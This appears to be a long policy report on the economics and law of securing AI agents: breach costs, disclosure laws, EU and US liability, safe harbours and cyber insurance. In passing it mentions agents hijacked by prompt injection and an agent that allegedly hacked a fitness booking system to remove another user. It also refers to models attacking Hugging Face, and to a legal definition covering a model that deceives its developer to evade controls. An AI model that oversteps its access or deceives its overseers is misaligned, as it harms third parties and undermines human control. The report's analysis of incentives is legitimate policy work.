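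Romanosky concluded that firms have no strong incentive to invest more in data security, but added that they may already be doing the right thing. His figures fit both views because they exclude what a breach costs outsiders. The security writer Bruce Schneier concludes in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

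Much higher figures for breach losses are usually averages. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the average breach cost a record $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Half of the paid US insurance claims in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) involved losses below $83,000, although the worst 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Verizon chose not to publish its average but says it would be above $1 million.

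A few huge losses can pull an average far above what most firms experience. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a median of $250,000 and an average of $7.84 million for the 921 incidents with known costs in Romanosky's data. One incident cost $750 million, which alone adds about $814,000 to the average, more than three times the median.

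The median is also a poor guide to how much a firm should spend, because it barely reflects the rare disasters that make up much of the expected loss. A firm needs the average loss for firms like itself, not a worldwide average that mixes banks with small shops. In Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of claims cost businesses with revenue under $25 million more than 7% of their revenue, compared with at most 2% for larger businesses.

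Both sources have biases. Verizon's figures leave out damage to reputation and other uninsured losses, but also incidents too small for the insurer to pay anything. IBM sells security products, and its average includes estimates of lost business.

Even a breach doesn't persuade every firm to spend more. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that 64% of 602 breached organisations planned to increase security spending afterwards. In a follow-up survey, 85% planned to do so after learning about the hacking abilities of advanced AI models. Some of the organisations that didn't plan an increase may already have been spending enough.

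### Do customers leave?

Few customers seem to leave a company after a breach, but those who stay may spend less. Abrardi and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,600 people by Ablon and colleagues (2016), in which only 11% had stopped dealing with a company after a breach. Janakiraman and colleagues (2018) found in a US department store's sales records that affected customers cut their spending by 30%, though loyal customers cut theirs by less. The sales records are better evidence of what customers do, but they come from a single retailer whose customers could easily shop elsewhere.

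In the customer-mail example, permanently losing 11% of customers would cost the company $3 million only if its whole customer base were worth about $27 million in future profit. Reputation may therefore be a strong incentive for a large retailer but a weak one for a small firm that holds sensitive data about people who buy little from it.

Patients may also react slowly. Kwon and Johnson (2015), as summarised by Abrardi and colleagues, studied more than 700 US hospitals and found that breaches had little immediate effect on appointments. In the long run, however, outpatient visits and admissions could fall substantially, particularly where hospitals had more competition. That should encourage hospitals with many rivals to protect data well, but Hydari and colleagues found more breaches in such markets, perhaps because managers give too little weight to a loss that builds up over years.

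### How investors react

An event study estimates how much an announcement changed a company's share price, using the wider market to judge what the price would otherwise have been. CISA cites a review of 28 such studies of breached companies, of which 20 found a statistically significant fall. Such falls are unlikely to be due to chance, but they can still be small. Kamiya and colleagues (cited by Abrardi and colleagues) found that breaches of personal data reduced shareholder value by 1.09% within three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $109 million, far more than a typical breach costs.

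Adding the fall in a company's share price to its breach costs would count some losses twice, because the price falls partly because investors expect those costs. Fleury and Salva (2025) found that investors were reacting more to expected future costs than to an immediate loss of sales. If the expected costs are fines and legal claims, the law causes part of the fall, so the fall can't show that damage to reputation would punish firms enough without the law.

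Evidence on longer-term effects is mixed. Abrardi and colleagues cite one study that found no significant effect on company performance over the four quarters after a breach, and another that found damage to market value lasting up to 36 months. CISA warns that long-term studies follow only a handful of large companies and that other events also move their share prices. Some studies find a stronger effect when reasonable safeguards could have prevented the breach. That is encouraging, because punishment is a better incentive when careless firms suffer more than unlucky ones.

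Investors also react to software flaws before anyone reports a breach. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a vulnerability in its product. The fall was larger for smaller vendors and when no patch was available. This is the most relevant evidence for agent developers because it concerns the company that made the product rather than the customer that used it. However, investors can punish only companies with traded shares, which make up less than 0.1% of US businesses, according to CISA.

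### What Equifax paid

Equifax sells credit records to lenders, so most of the people whose records leaked in its 2017 breach were not its customers. The breach affected at least 145.5 million US consumers, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. These consumers couldn't punish Equifax by moving their records to another credit bureau.

Equifax announced the breach in September 2017. Its share price fell by about a third in just over a week and took roughly two years to recover. But Equifax reported that its 2017 revenue rose by 7% and its net income by 20%, even after $114 million in breach costs net of insurance payments.

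The damage was clearer the next year, when Equifax reported that net income had fallen 49%, to $299.8 million. Revenue still rose 1%, so higher costs must explain most of the fall in profit. If revenue had kept growing at 7%, it would have been about $200 million higher, though other causes may also have slowed growth. In a later filing reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, Equifax acknowledged that damaged customer relationships had hurt its revenue "for a period of time".

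Equifax then agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million. According to the campaign group EPIC, consumers could claim free credit monitoring or $125, though the cash payment could shrink if many people applied. People who could document lost time and money could claim up to $20,000. Even if the full $700 million had gone to the US consumers affected, each would have received less than $5. If the breach had done them an average of $20 of harm each, their total loss would have been $2.9 billion, about four times the settlement.

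Cybersecurity Dive lists Equifax among five companies that lost more than $1 billion from cyber incidents. CISA's much lower figure of $164 million was based on early cost estimates, which shows how long a company can take to pay for a large breach. Equifax's punishment was severe, but much of it came from legal claims, so the case offers only limited support for the view that reputation can correct under-investment in security without intervention.

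### The case against market failure

In *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, Hahn and Layne-Farrar doubt that the market fails as badly as many security economists believe. They argue that the available data don't show serious damage from every kind of security problem. Businesses that use software may already have fairly strong reasons to take sensible precautions, and their demand for security has produced private remedies. They think most proposed regulations would need changes before they did more good than harm, so they want the government to start by encouraging better data collection and securing its own systems. Microsoft helped fund their research, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

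Economists of the Austrian school, who study how markets discover and correct mistakes, point out that perfect security is impossible and that people reasonably give up some security for speed, convenience or a lower price, so a breach doesn't prove that the market has failed. They would judge a market by how quickly it fixes its problems, and would compare it with oversight by real regulators, who also make mistakes.

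Software patching supports the view that market pressure can improve security. In 2005, vendors had patches ready for only 40% of vulnerabilities by the time the public learned of them. Shahzad, Shafiq and Liu (2012) found that the share exceeded 85% in every year from 2008 to 2011. Microsoft had moved to monthly patches in 2003, after business customers threatened to leave and researchers published flaws in its software.

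Private groups have also made their own rules. Card companies agreed on a common security standard in 2004, and can fine or expel businesses that don't protect card data. In 2014, four security companies founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members must share a minimum amount of data on threats every day. Members score the quality of each other's data, so a company can't easily benefit from the group without contributing.

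These examples are good evidence that markets sometimes correct poor security. They also show that correction requires someone who can see the problem and has the power to demand a fix. Card companies can see fraud on their networks, lose money from it and control who may join. US law already puts much of the fraud loss on banks, so the card standard isn't purely a response to reputation. Microsoft's business customers could see the published flaws and had enough buying power to demand changes. The furniture shop's customers can't see its security flaws and don't have enough buying power to get them fixed.

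Austrian economists also cite the rapid growth of mobile banking as evidence that customers are satisfied with its security, but this evidence is weak because people may keep using a service whose risks they can't see or whose failures hurt others. For example, computer sales grew while infected machines were sending spam to strangers.

The sceptics are right that showing a market failure doesn't justify every rule meant to fix it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, for example, a weak rule makes a product less safe. But waiting for the market to correct itself also needs to be justified, because outsiders bear losses until it does. Hahn and Layne-Farrar's call for better data is better supported than their general doubts, because concern for reputation can't push firms to improve security unless people learn about breaches.

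### What disclosure laws change

US states have passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. The laws took effect at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft in states with and without them. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%, as Abrardi and colleagues report.

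The effect is useful but modest, and firms may be responsible for only part of it. They may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing notices, or people may have protected themselves after receiving one, for instance by watching their accounts more closely. Another study found that firms responded to the laws by holding more cash, probably to prepare for lawsuits and lost business. Cash helps a firm survive a breach but doesn't make one less likely.

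Newer laws require firms to report incidents to governments:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, ransom payments within 24 | CISA |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | State emergency services office |
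| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Breaches likely to put people at risk, within 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | National authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Severe incidents and vulnerabilities under attack, with a first warning within 24 hours | Cyber security authorities, and affected users |
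| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property | The EU's AI Office |

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule from CISA. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026.

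These laws can cover incidents involving agents even where they don't mention agents. If a hijacked agent leaks a European shop's customer records, the GDPR applies just as it would if a thief had used a stolen password. But reports to a government have little effect on a firm's reputation if buyers don't see them. CIRCIA and SB 53 both shield individual reports from public-records requests, and California's public summaries will be anonymous. Confidentiality may encourage firms to report candidly, but it prevents customers from using the reports to compare vendors.

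### Which agent incidents stay hidden

US breach-notification laws mainly protect personal data, so many agent incidents fall outside them. They generally don't require a firm to announce that its agent paid a false invoice or deleted company files. In the furniture example, the shop would probably have to tell customers about their stolen records if those records contained the kinds of data the law covers, but the same law would not require it to tell them about the malicious file its agent sent to the timber supplier.

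SB 53 covers only the most serious incidents. They include deaths or injuries from a model that its developer has lost control of, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls also counts if it materially increases such a risk. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not qualify, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records.

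Firms also can't report breaches they don't notice, and about half of organisations can't audit everything their agents do. Better records alone may not solve the problem, since OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own logs.

Even when firms notice an incident, they may stay silent. Abrardi and colleagues cite an FBI finding that fewer than 20% of companies hit by Hive, a ransomware gang, told the US government. Suppose the company in the customer-mail example would lose $3 million in profit if its customers learned of a breach, but they learn of only one breach in five. The expected punishment per breach falls to $600,000, and the amount the company is best off spending on security drops from $300,000 to about $153,000.

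When a shop reports a breach involving an AI agent, the agent's developer may still be unharmed. The shop usually explains in its breach notice what data it lost, but it doesn't have to name the agent or the model behind it. Customers may then leave the shop while other shops keep buying the same agent.

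## Would making firms liable lead them to secure their agents?

Liability can make a firm pay for a breach even if its customers never hear about it. If the furniture shop or its agent's developer had to pay compensation for the stolen records and the closed warehouse, it would have a reason to prevent both even if its reputation weren't at risk. But contracts and court rules leave victims to bear many such losses.

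### Why victims often can't recover their losses

Software companies usually license their products "as is", which means they promise little or nothing about quality or security. They also tend to cap what a customer can claim. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) describes a lawsuit against Accellion, a supplier of file-transfer software. One of its customers had paid a $2 million ransom after an attack, and the customer's insurer sued Accellion for $2.4 million, arguing that the company had negligently failed to warn the customer about flaws. Accellion replied that it owed at most the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The two sides settled without any payment.

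If that cap had held, it would have cut Accellion's potential losses by about 98%. Customers rarely negotiate such terms away, partly because vendors have more market power.

An agent can involve several of these contracts. The model provider limits its liability to the developer, and the developer limits its own liability to the deployer. A seller may also require the buyer to cover the seller's costs if an outsider sues. The deployer can end up with most of the risk while knowing the least about how easily an attacker could trick the model.

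Outsiders haven't signed these contracts, so the caps generally don't bind them. But in negligence cases, courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the victim's property. The timber supplier might recover the value of a machine that the malicious file wrecked, but it would struggle to recover a week's lost orders.

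Many losses are also too small to sue over. If 20,000 customers split the $3 million loss in the customer-mail example equally, each would lose $150, less than a lawyer would charge to take the case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an even smaller loss in Australia, where a user asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

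### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union applies a much stricter rule to a narrow set of losses. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, however careful it was. It can't limit this duty by contract, and it owes just as much if a hacker exploited the defect.

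The directive covers only harm to individuals, and only some kinds of harm:

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked agent injures someone by tampering with a heating system | Yes |
| A consumer's agent deletes family photos | Yes, unless the consumer can restore them at no cost |
| A shop's agent leaks customers' records | No, because it excludes data leaks |
| Thieves use the records to take a customer's money | Probably not, because it excludes purely financial loss |
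| A malicious file shuts a supplier's warehouse | No, because it excludes businesses' losses |

So the directive would do almost nothing for the victims in the furniture example. The shop's customers could still seek compensation under the GDPR, and the supplier could try suing under national contract or negligence law. The directive will matter more for agents that control physical equipment or consumers' own files.

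Even for covered losses, victims must show that the agent was defective, which means less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A security flaw can make an agent defective. But no developer knows how to eliminate prompt injection, so a court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect an agent to resist every attack. Broad default permissions would be easier to call a defect, because the developer could have narrowed them. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defense should rarely work for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years.

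The European Parliament and Council also made these claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of the victims in the furniture example. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by businesses and claims for financial losses that national law already recognised. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a firm's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

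Each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late in preparing. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished; its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Until a country passes its law, victims there may have to rely on older rules, because one private party generally can't sue another on the basis of an EU directive alone.

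The new rules apply to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, so they don't automatically cover agents already on sale by then. But an update that substantially changes an agent makes it a new product, and developers update agents often.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no comparable law for software, though victims can sue under general negligence and product-liability law. Some practitioners expect little from such suits. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that participants at a government summit on software security in August 2024 complained, too sweepingly, that no US law made producers liable even when their software failed in ordinary conditions.

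Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that courts can adapt these older rules to agents. In his view, agents resemble ordinary products, and their developers are usually best placed to make them safe and to spread the cost through prices. However, US product-liability law is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty part in one car. Courts usually treat an AI system's bad output as a design defect, for which the victim must show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer.

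Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be strictly liable for the resulting harm. This would help with agents that make mistakes because of flawed data. It fits prompt injection less well, because attackers can trick even a model trained on excellent data.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable under current law, at least if judges think AI is useful to society. Victims would instead have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its system. That is hard while people disagree about what reasonable care requires. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

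Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, points out that a court doesn't always need to understand how an AI system works. If a driverless car runs a red light, the court can infer that someone was at fault. That inference is weaker for a hijacked agent, since careful firms suffer breaches too.

OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or danger to the public. The lawsuits may settle some questions about AI companies' duties, but they don't concern hijacked agents. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a more closely related incident, its models' attack on Hugging Face.

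Axios interprets the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. State officials can act even when customers have signed away their right to sue or have lost too little to bother suing. But an agent's failure doesn't by itself show that its developer broke any of these laws.

### How much care each rule produces

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In theory, either rule can lead firms to adopt the right amount of security.

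In the customer-mail example, strict liability would make the company pay for the outsiders' $3 million loss as well as its own $1 million loss. The amount it would be best off spending on precautions would then rise from $100,000 to the ideal $300,000. A negligence rule can produce the same result. Herbosch describes a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A court that applied this test perfectly would require $300,000 of precautions. Taking them would limit the company's expected cost to $400,000, compared with more than $700,000 if it took fewer and had to pay for every breach.

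| Rule | Company's security spending | Company's expected cost | Outsiders' expected uncompensated loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Strict liability, but the company can lose at most $2 million | $183,000 | $466,000 | $283,000 | $749,000 |
| Strict liability, but outsiders recover only half the time | $216,000 | $532,000 | $190,000 | $722,000 |
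| Negligence, with $300,000 of precautions required | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Strict liability, always paid in full | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |

The company that can lose at most $2 million is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. It therefore has no reason to care about damages above that amount. The problem is worse for smaller firms. In this example, a start-up with $250,000 to lose would spend nothing on security, even under strict liability.

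If outsiders recover damages only half the time, courts could correct the incentive by doubling the award. The company would then owe $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. But this works only for firms that can pay the doubled amount, and a company with only $2 million couldn't.

A negligence rule works better when firms have limited assets, because a firm can avoid liability altogether by being careful. The company with $2 million at stake would still take the required precautions, since its expected cost would be $400,000 with them and at least $466,000 with anything less. In this example, the rule works as long as the company has at least about $1.6 million to lose.

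These results depend on a court being able to tell what the company did and what it should have done. If the court accepted $100,000 of precautions as reasonable, the company would spend only that much. The rule can also fail because victims must prove causation. Suppose the company spent $100,000 when it should have spent $300,000. Of 100 such companies, 20 would suffer a breach, but 10 of those breaches would have happened even if the companies had spent $300,000. A victim who must show that negligence *more likely than not* caused the loss would fail, because the chance that it did is exactly 50%. The company could then spend only $100,000 and owe outsiders nothing.

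Herbosch proposes borrowing a remedy from medical malpractice law. When a careless doctor may have deprived a patient of the chance of recovery, some courts award damages in proportion to the probability that the carelessness caused the harm. Under this rule, the company would owe outsiders half of their $3 million loss after a breach. Its expected cost would be $600,000 if it spent $100,000 on security and $400,000 if it spent $300,000, so it would take proper care. The probability that carelessness caused the breach is hard to estimate, however, especially when the company kept poor records.

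### Who would stop using agents?

Even when both rules lead to the same precautions, the choice between them affects how many firms use agents. Suppose the agent in the example would save the company $500,000 in labour. Under negligence, the company would use it and come out $100,000 ahead. But security and breaches would cost $700,000 in total, so society as a whole would be $200,000 worse off. Strict liability would make the company pay the full $700,000, so it would keep its human staff.

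The main advantage of strict liability for agents is that it gives firms a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all. Under a negligence rule, a court can judge whether a firm took precautions with an agent, but it will seldom ask whether the firm should have used one.

However, Herbosch warns that early use of AI can also benefit people who neither build nor pay for it, for instance because developers learn how to make later systems safer. If the agent saved the company $600,000 and brought others $200,000 of benefits, it would be worth its $700,000 total cost. Under strict liability, the company would still reject it, because the company would bear the full cost but save only $600,000.

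Those benefits don't by themselves justify making victims pay, because a government could subsidise research or early use and still require firms to compensate the people their agents harm. Where such a subsidy is unlikely, a negligence rule is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves outsiders to bear some of the losses that agents cause.

### Can a safe harbour improve security?

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed combining a safe harbour with more liability for software vendors. It aimed to shift liability to companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software" (quoted in Woods). Congress had passed no such law by the time the administration left office in January 2025, so the plan shows that the idea had political support but provides no evidence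 on whether it works.

Some states have enacted safe harbours. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business can defend itself against certain lawsuits over data breaches by showing that it followed a written security programme based on a recognised framework. How extensive the programme must be depends partly on the business's size and resources.

Ohio's approach gives firms a clearer target than "reasonable care". But victims already struggle to win the suits it protects firms from, so the protection is a weaker incentive than it would be under strict liability. The approach also depends on the frameworks being updated as the technology changes. A firm might satisfy a framework that covers passwords and patches in detail but barely addresses what an agent may do after reading a stranger's email.

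The standard has to be demanding enough to reduce risk. If the company in the example could earn full protection from liability with $100,000 of precautions, it would spend $100,000 and stop, just as it would with no liability. A standard that could be met with paperwork would be worse. If the company could earn protection with $50,000 of policies and reports that prevented no breaches, it would pay for them, spend another $100,000 on real security and owe outsiders nothing. The total cost would be $950,000, more than with no liability.

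A standard can also be too high. If the alternative were strict liability, the company would meet a standard that cost it up to about $646,000, more than twice the ideal amount. If meeting the standard cost more than that, the company would ignore the safe harbour, spend $300,000 and accept liability.

Huang, Biczók and Liu (2024), in *Incentivizing Secure Software Development*, model a safe harbour in which a vendor undergoes repeated audits and escapes liability if it eventually passes. The vendor chooses whether to take part, and after each audit it can invest more in security or quit. They find that a vendor that joins does best by never quitting, whether it invests all at once or in steps. They recommend making audits highly accurate but not too strict.

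In the customer-mail example, suppose an audit always passes a company that spends $300,000 on security but sometimes passes one that spends less. If a company that fails faces full liability, spending less is worthwhile only if the audit would wrongly pass it more than about 81% of the time. An auditor that barely checks, as TRUSTe did with websites, could be wrong that often, even though staying below that rate looks easy.

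### Which company should pay?

Outsiders have no say in whether a firm uses an agent. If the agent harms them, they usually need a claim against the deployer, because the deployer made that choice and is often identifiable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver, who can weigh the risk of choosing a self-driving car, with a patient, who can't because they don't know that the hospital is using AI.

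A deployer may still deserve compensation from its suppliers. Herbosch argues that a deployer's responsibility should grow with its ability to understand the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear some of the blame for a mistake. Developers should therefore warn their customers about an agent's weaknesses. But a vague warning that "agents can make mistakes" would do little to help a small shop decide which permissions to remove. Under the EU directive, a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe.

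In the earlier warranty example, no way of splitting the $1,000 loss led both the provider and the deployer to take their $30 precautions. A negligence rule can solve this. Suppose the provider pays the whole loss if it skipped its precaution, and the deployer pays otherwise. Skipping the precaution raises the chance of a breach by five percentage points, so the provider would expect to pay at least $50 and spends the $30 instead. The deployer then expects to bear any loss itself, so it also spends $30.

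For agents, this would mean that the deployer compensates outsiders and then recovers the money from a careless provider or developer. This works only if a court can find out how the provider trained and tested its model. Contracts would also have to leave the deployer's claim intact. A $42,000 cap on a multimillion-dollar loss, for example, would eliminate most of the claim.

The EU directive makes companies jointly liable when each is responsible for the same damage. A victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. If a flaw in a model makes an agent defective, a victim could collect from a wealthy model provider when the agent's developer is bankrupt. This reduces the judgment-proof problem and gives providers a reason to watch what developers build. But a provider can avoid liability by proving that the developer's design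 caused the defect, for example because it gave the agent too much access.

### Insurers as plaintiffs

Woods thinks insurers could bring many of the cases that victims don't. If an insurer covers a hospital's losses from an attack that exploited carelessly made software, it can in principle take over the hospital's legal claim and sue the vendor, a process called subrogation. Woods has a stake in the subject because he works for Coalition, a cyber insurer, as well as the University of Edinburgh.

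Insurers rarely sue software vendors, partly because many contracts contain clauses that bar such suits. Woods proposes a law that would void those clauses. Courts should also ignore a victim's insurance when setting damages. Otherwise, a vendor would pay less merely because its customer was prudent enough to buy insurance.

His third proposal concerns who is paid first when a vendor owes damages. Suppose a hospital loses $3 million, its insurer pays $2 million and the vendor has to pay $1 million. Under the usual rule in many US states, the hospital receives the vendor's payment because it is still $1 million short, so the insurer gains nothing by suing. Woods suggests paying the insurer first could be appropriate for software. This would disadvantage underinsured hospitals, but they currently have little chance of recovering anything from the vendor.

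Insurers also have evidence that no single victim has, because they can compare breaches across many firms. Suppose customers using one vendor's agent suffer three times as many breaches as otherwise similar firms. If the agent causes the difference, about two-thirds of those customers' breaches would not have happened without it, which is above the 50% threshold that courts usually apply for causation. But firms that choose that agent may also be careless in other ways, so the insurer would have to rule out that explanation.

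Recovery suits wouldn't solve the whole problem. They are expensive and can damage relations with customers, and an insurer may have insured both sides. The suits also recover only insured losses. If the furniture shop's policy doesn't pay its supplier, the shop's insurer can't sue over the supplier's lost week. Insurers may also not be good at enforcing security.

### Small developers and open software

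Liability could burden small developers more than large ones. One claim could bankrupt a careful start-up, while a large rival could absorb the same loss. Larger firms can also spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales. But a small firm can't lose more than it has, so strict liability may deter it too little.

The European Parliament and Council allow a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its own product to agree not to pass the cost of claims on to that firm. Victims can still sue either company. This protects small suppliers without making victims pay, but it gives the suppliers less reason to fix flaws in their software unless the larger company checks their work.

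Volunteers who give away open-source software earn nothing from it that could cover liability claims. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. This division seems sensible because the company earns money from the product and decides how to use the code.

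The exemption's boundary is less clear when a business gives software away. Januschewsky, who makes software himself, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers open AI models that companies release to attract customers for paid services. Until courts decide, a developer that builds an agent on a free model should expect to pay claims over the model's flaws, perhaps with nobody to share the cost.

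Strict liability could also encourage a large firm to run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. In the customer-mail example, a subsidiary with $250,000 in assets would spend nothing on security, even if its parent were worth billions. Lawmakers could make the parent liable, or require any firm with a high-risk agent to hold enough capital or insurance to pay for the harm the agent could cause.

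## Can insurers make firms secure their agents?

Insurance would help compensate the victims of a subsidiary with few assets. It would make the subsidiary's agents safer only if the insurer charged more for careless use or refused to cover it. Otherwise, moral hazard could make the agents less safe than they would be without insurance. Insurers have several ways to counteract moral hazard.

### How a policy changes what a firm spends

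An insurer can make the customer bear part of each loss, usually through a deductible, the amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. It can charge careful customers less, refuse to cover firms that lack a particular security control, and check during the year that the control still works. It can also reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms.

Suppose the company in the customer-mail example is liable for the full $4 million loss and able to pay it. Without insurance, it spends the ideal $300,000 on security. In the table, each premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

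| Insurance | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Premium | Company's expected uninsured loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | 10% | $0 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Full cover, premium ignores precautions | $0 | 40% | $1,600,000 | $0 | $1,600,000 |
| Company pays the first $1 million, premium ignores precautions | $100,000 | 20% | $600,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
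| Full cover, premium tracks precautions | $300,000 | 10% | $400,000 | $0 | $700,000 |

With full cover at a flat premium, the company spends nothing on security, because its precautions would save money only for the insurer. The insurer expects this and charges $1.6 million. Both sides would prefer a deal in which the company spends $300,000 on security and pays a much lower premium, but the insurer can't offer that deal unless it can check the spending.

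The deductible brings the company's spending on precautions back up to $100,000, the same amount it would choose if it were liable only for its own quarter of the loss. If the premium depends on the company's precautions, spending returns to the full $300,000, even though the insurer pays for every breach. The company saves nothing on average compared with having no insurance, but it swaps a possible $4 million loss for a predictable bill.

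The premium doesn't have to track expected claims perfectly. If it falls by only 50 cents for each dollar that precautions take off expected claims, the company still spends $183,000 on precautions.

Real discounts may be too small to matter much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical cyber insurance premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, the most the policy will pay, so $4 million of cover costs between $2,000 and $20,000 a year. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, which would save a firm with that cover at most $5,000 a year. That might pay for setting up multi-factor authentication, but not for somebody to read an agent's logs. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that provides insurance for AI, but did this research before joining.

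A requirement can influence a firm more than a discount, because a firm that ignores it loses the whole policy and perhaps also the customers and lenders who insist on proof of insurance.

### What cyber insurers have achieved

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses such as ransomware attacks and data theft, is the closest precedent for insuring agents. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance has done little to reduce customers' risk.

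Insurers started with little data. Organisations rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, so early policies mostly covered those. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing tactics, which made past claims a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

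Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a firm used multi-factor authentication but not whether it had set it up properly. An insurer that insisted on inspecting a firm's security more closely risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Most premiums therefore depended on a firm's revenue or industry. Those are reasonable guides to what a breach might cost, but a firm can't lower its premium by improving its security if the insurer doesn't measure it.

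Insurers often couldn't tell even from their own claims which precautions worked. After a breach, the insurer may supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. Keeping no record protects the customer from liability but makes the next breach harder to prevent. An agent's logs would create the same conflict, since investigators can use them to explain how an attack succeeded, and a plaintiff can use them to prove that the deployer gave the agent too much access.

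Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires. They have also agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of intrusion.

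Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware by requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier. They blame the delay on competition, because an insurer that demands better security tends to lose business when cover is cheap and plentiful.

Two measurements suggest that insurers' efforts reduced losses. The first is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues conclude that the better insurers' customers suffered fewer or smaller losses during the ransomware surge. They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%.

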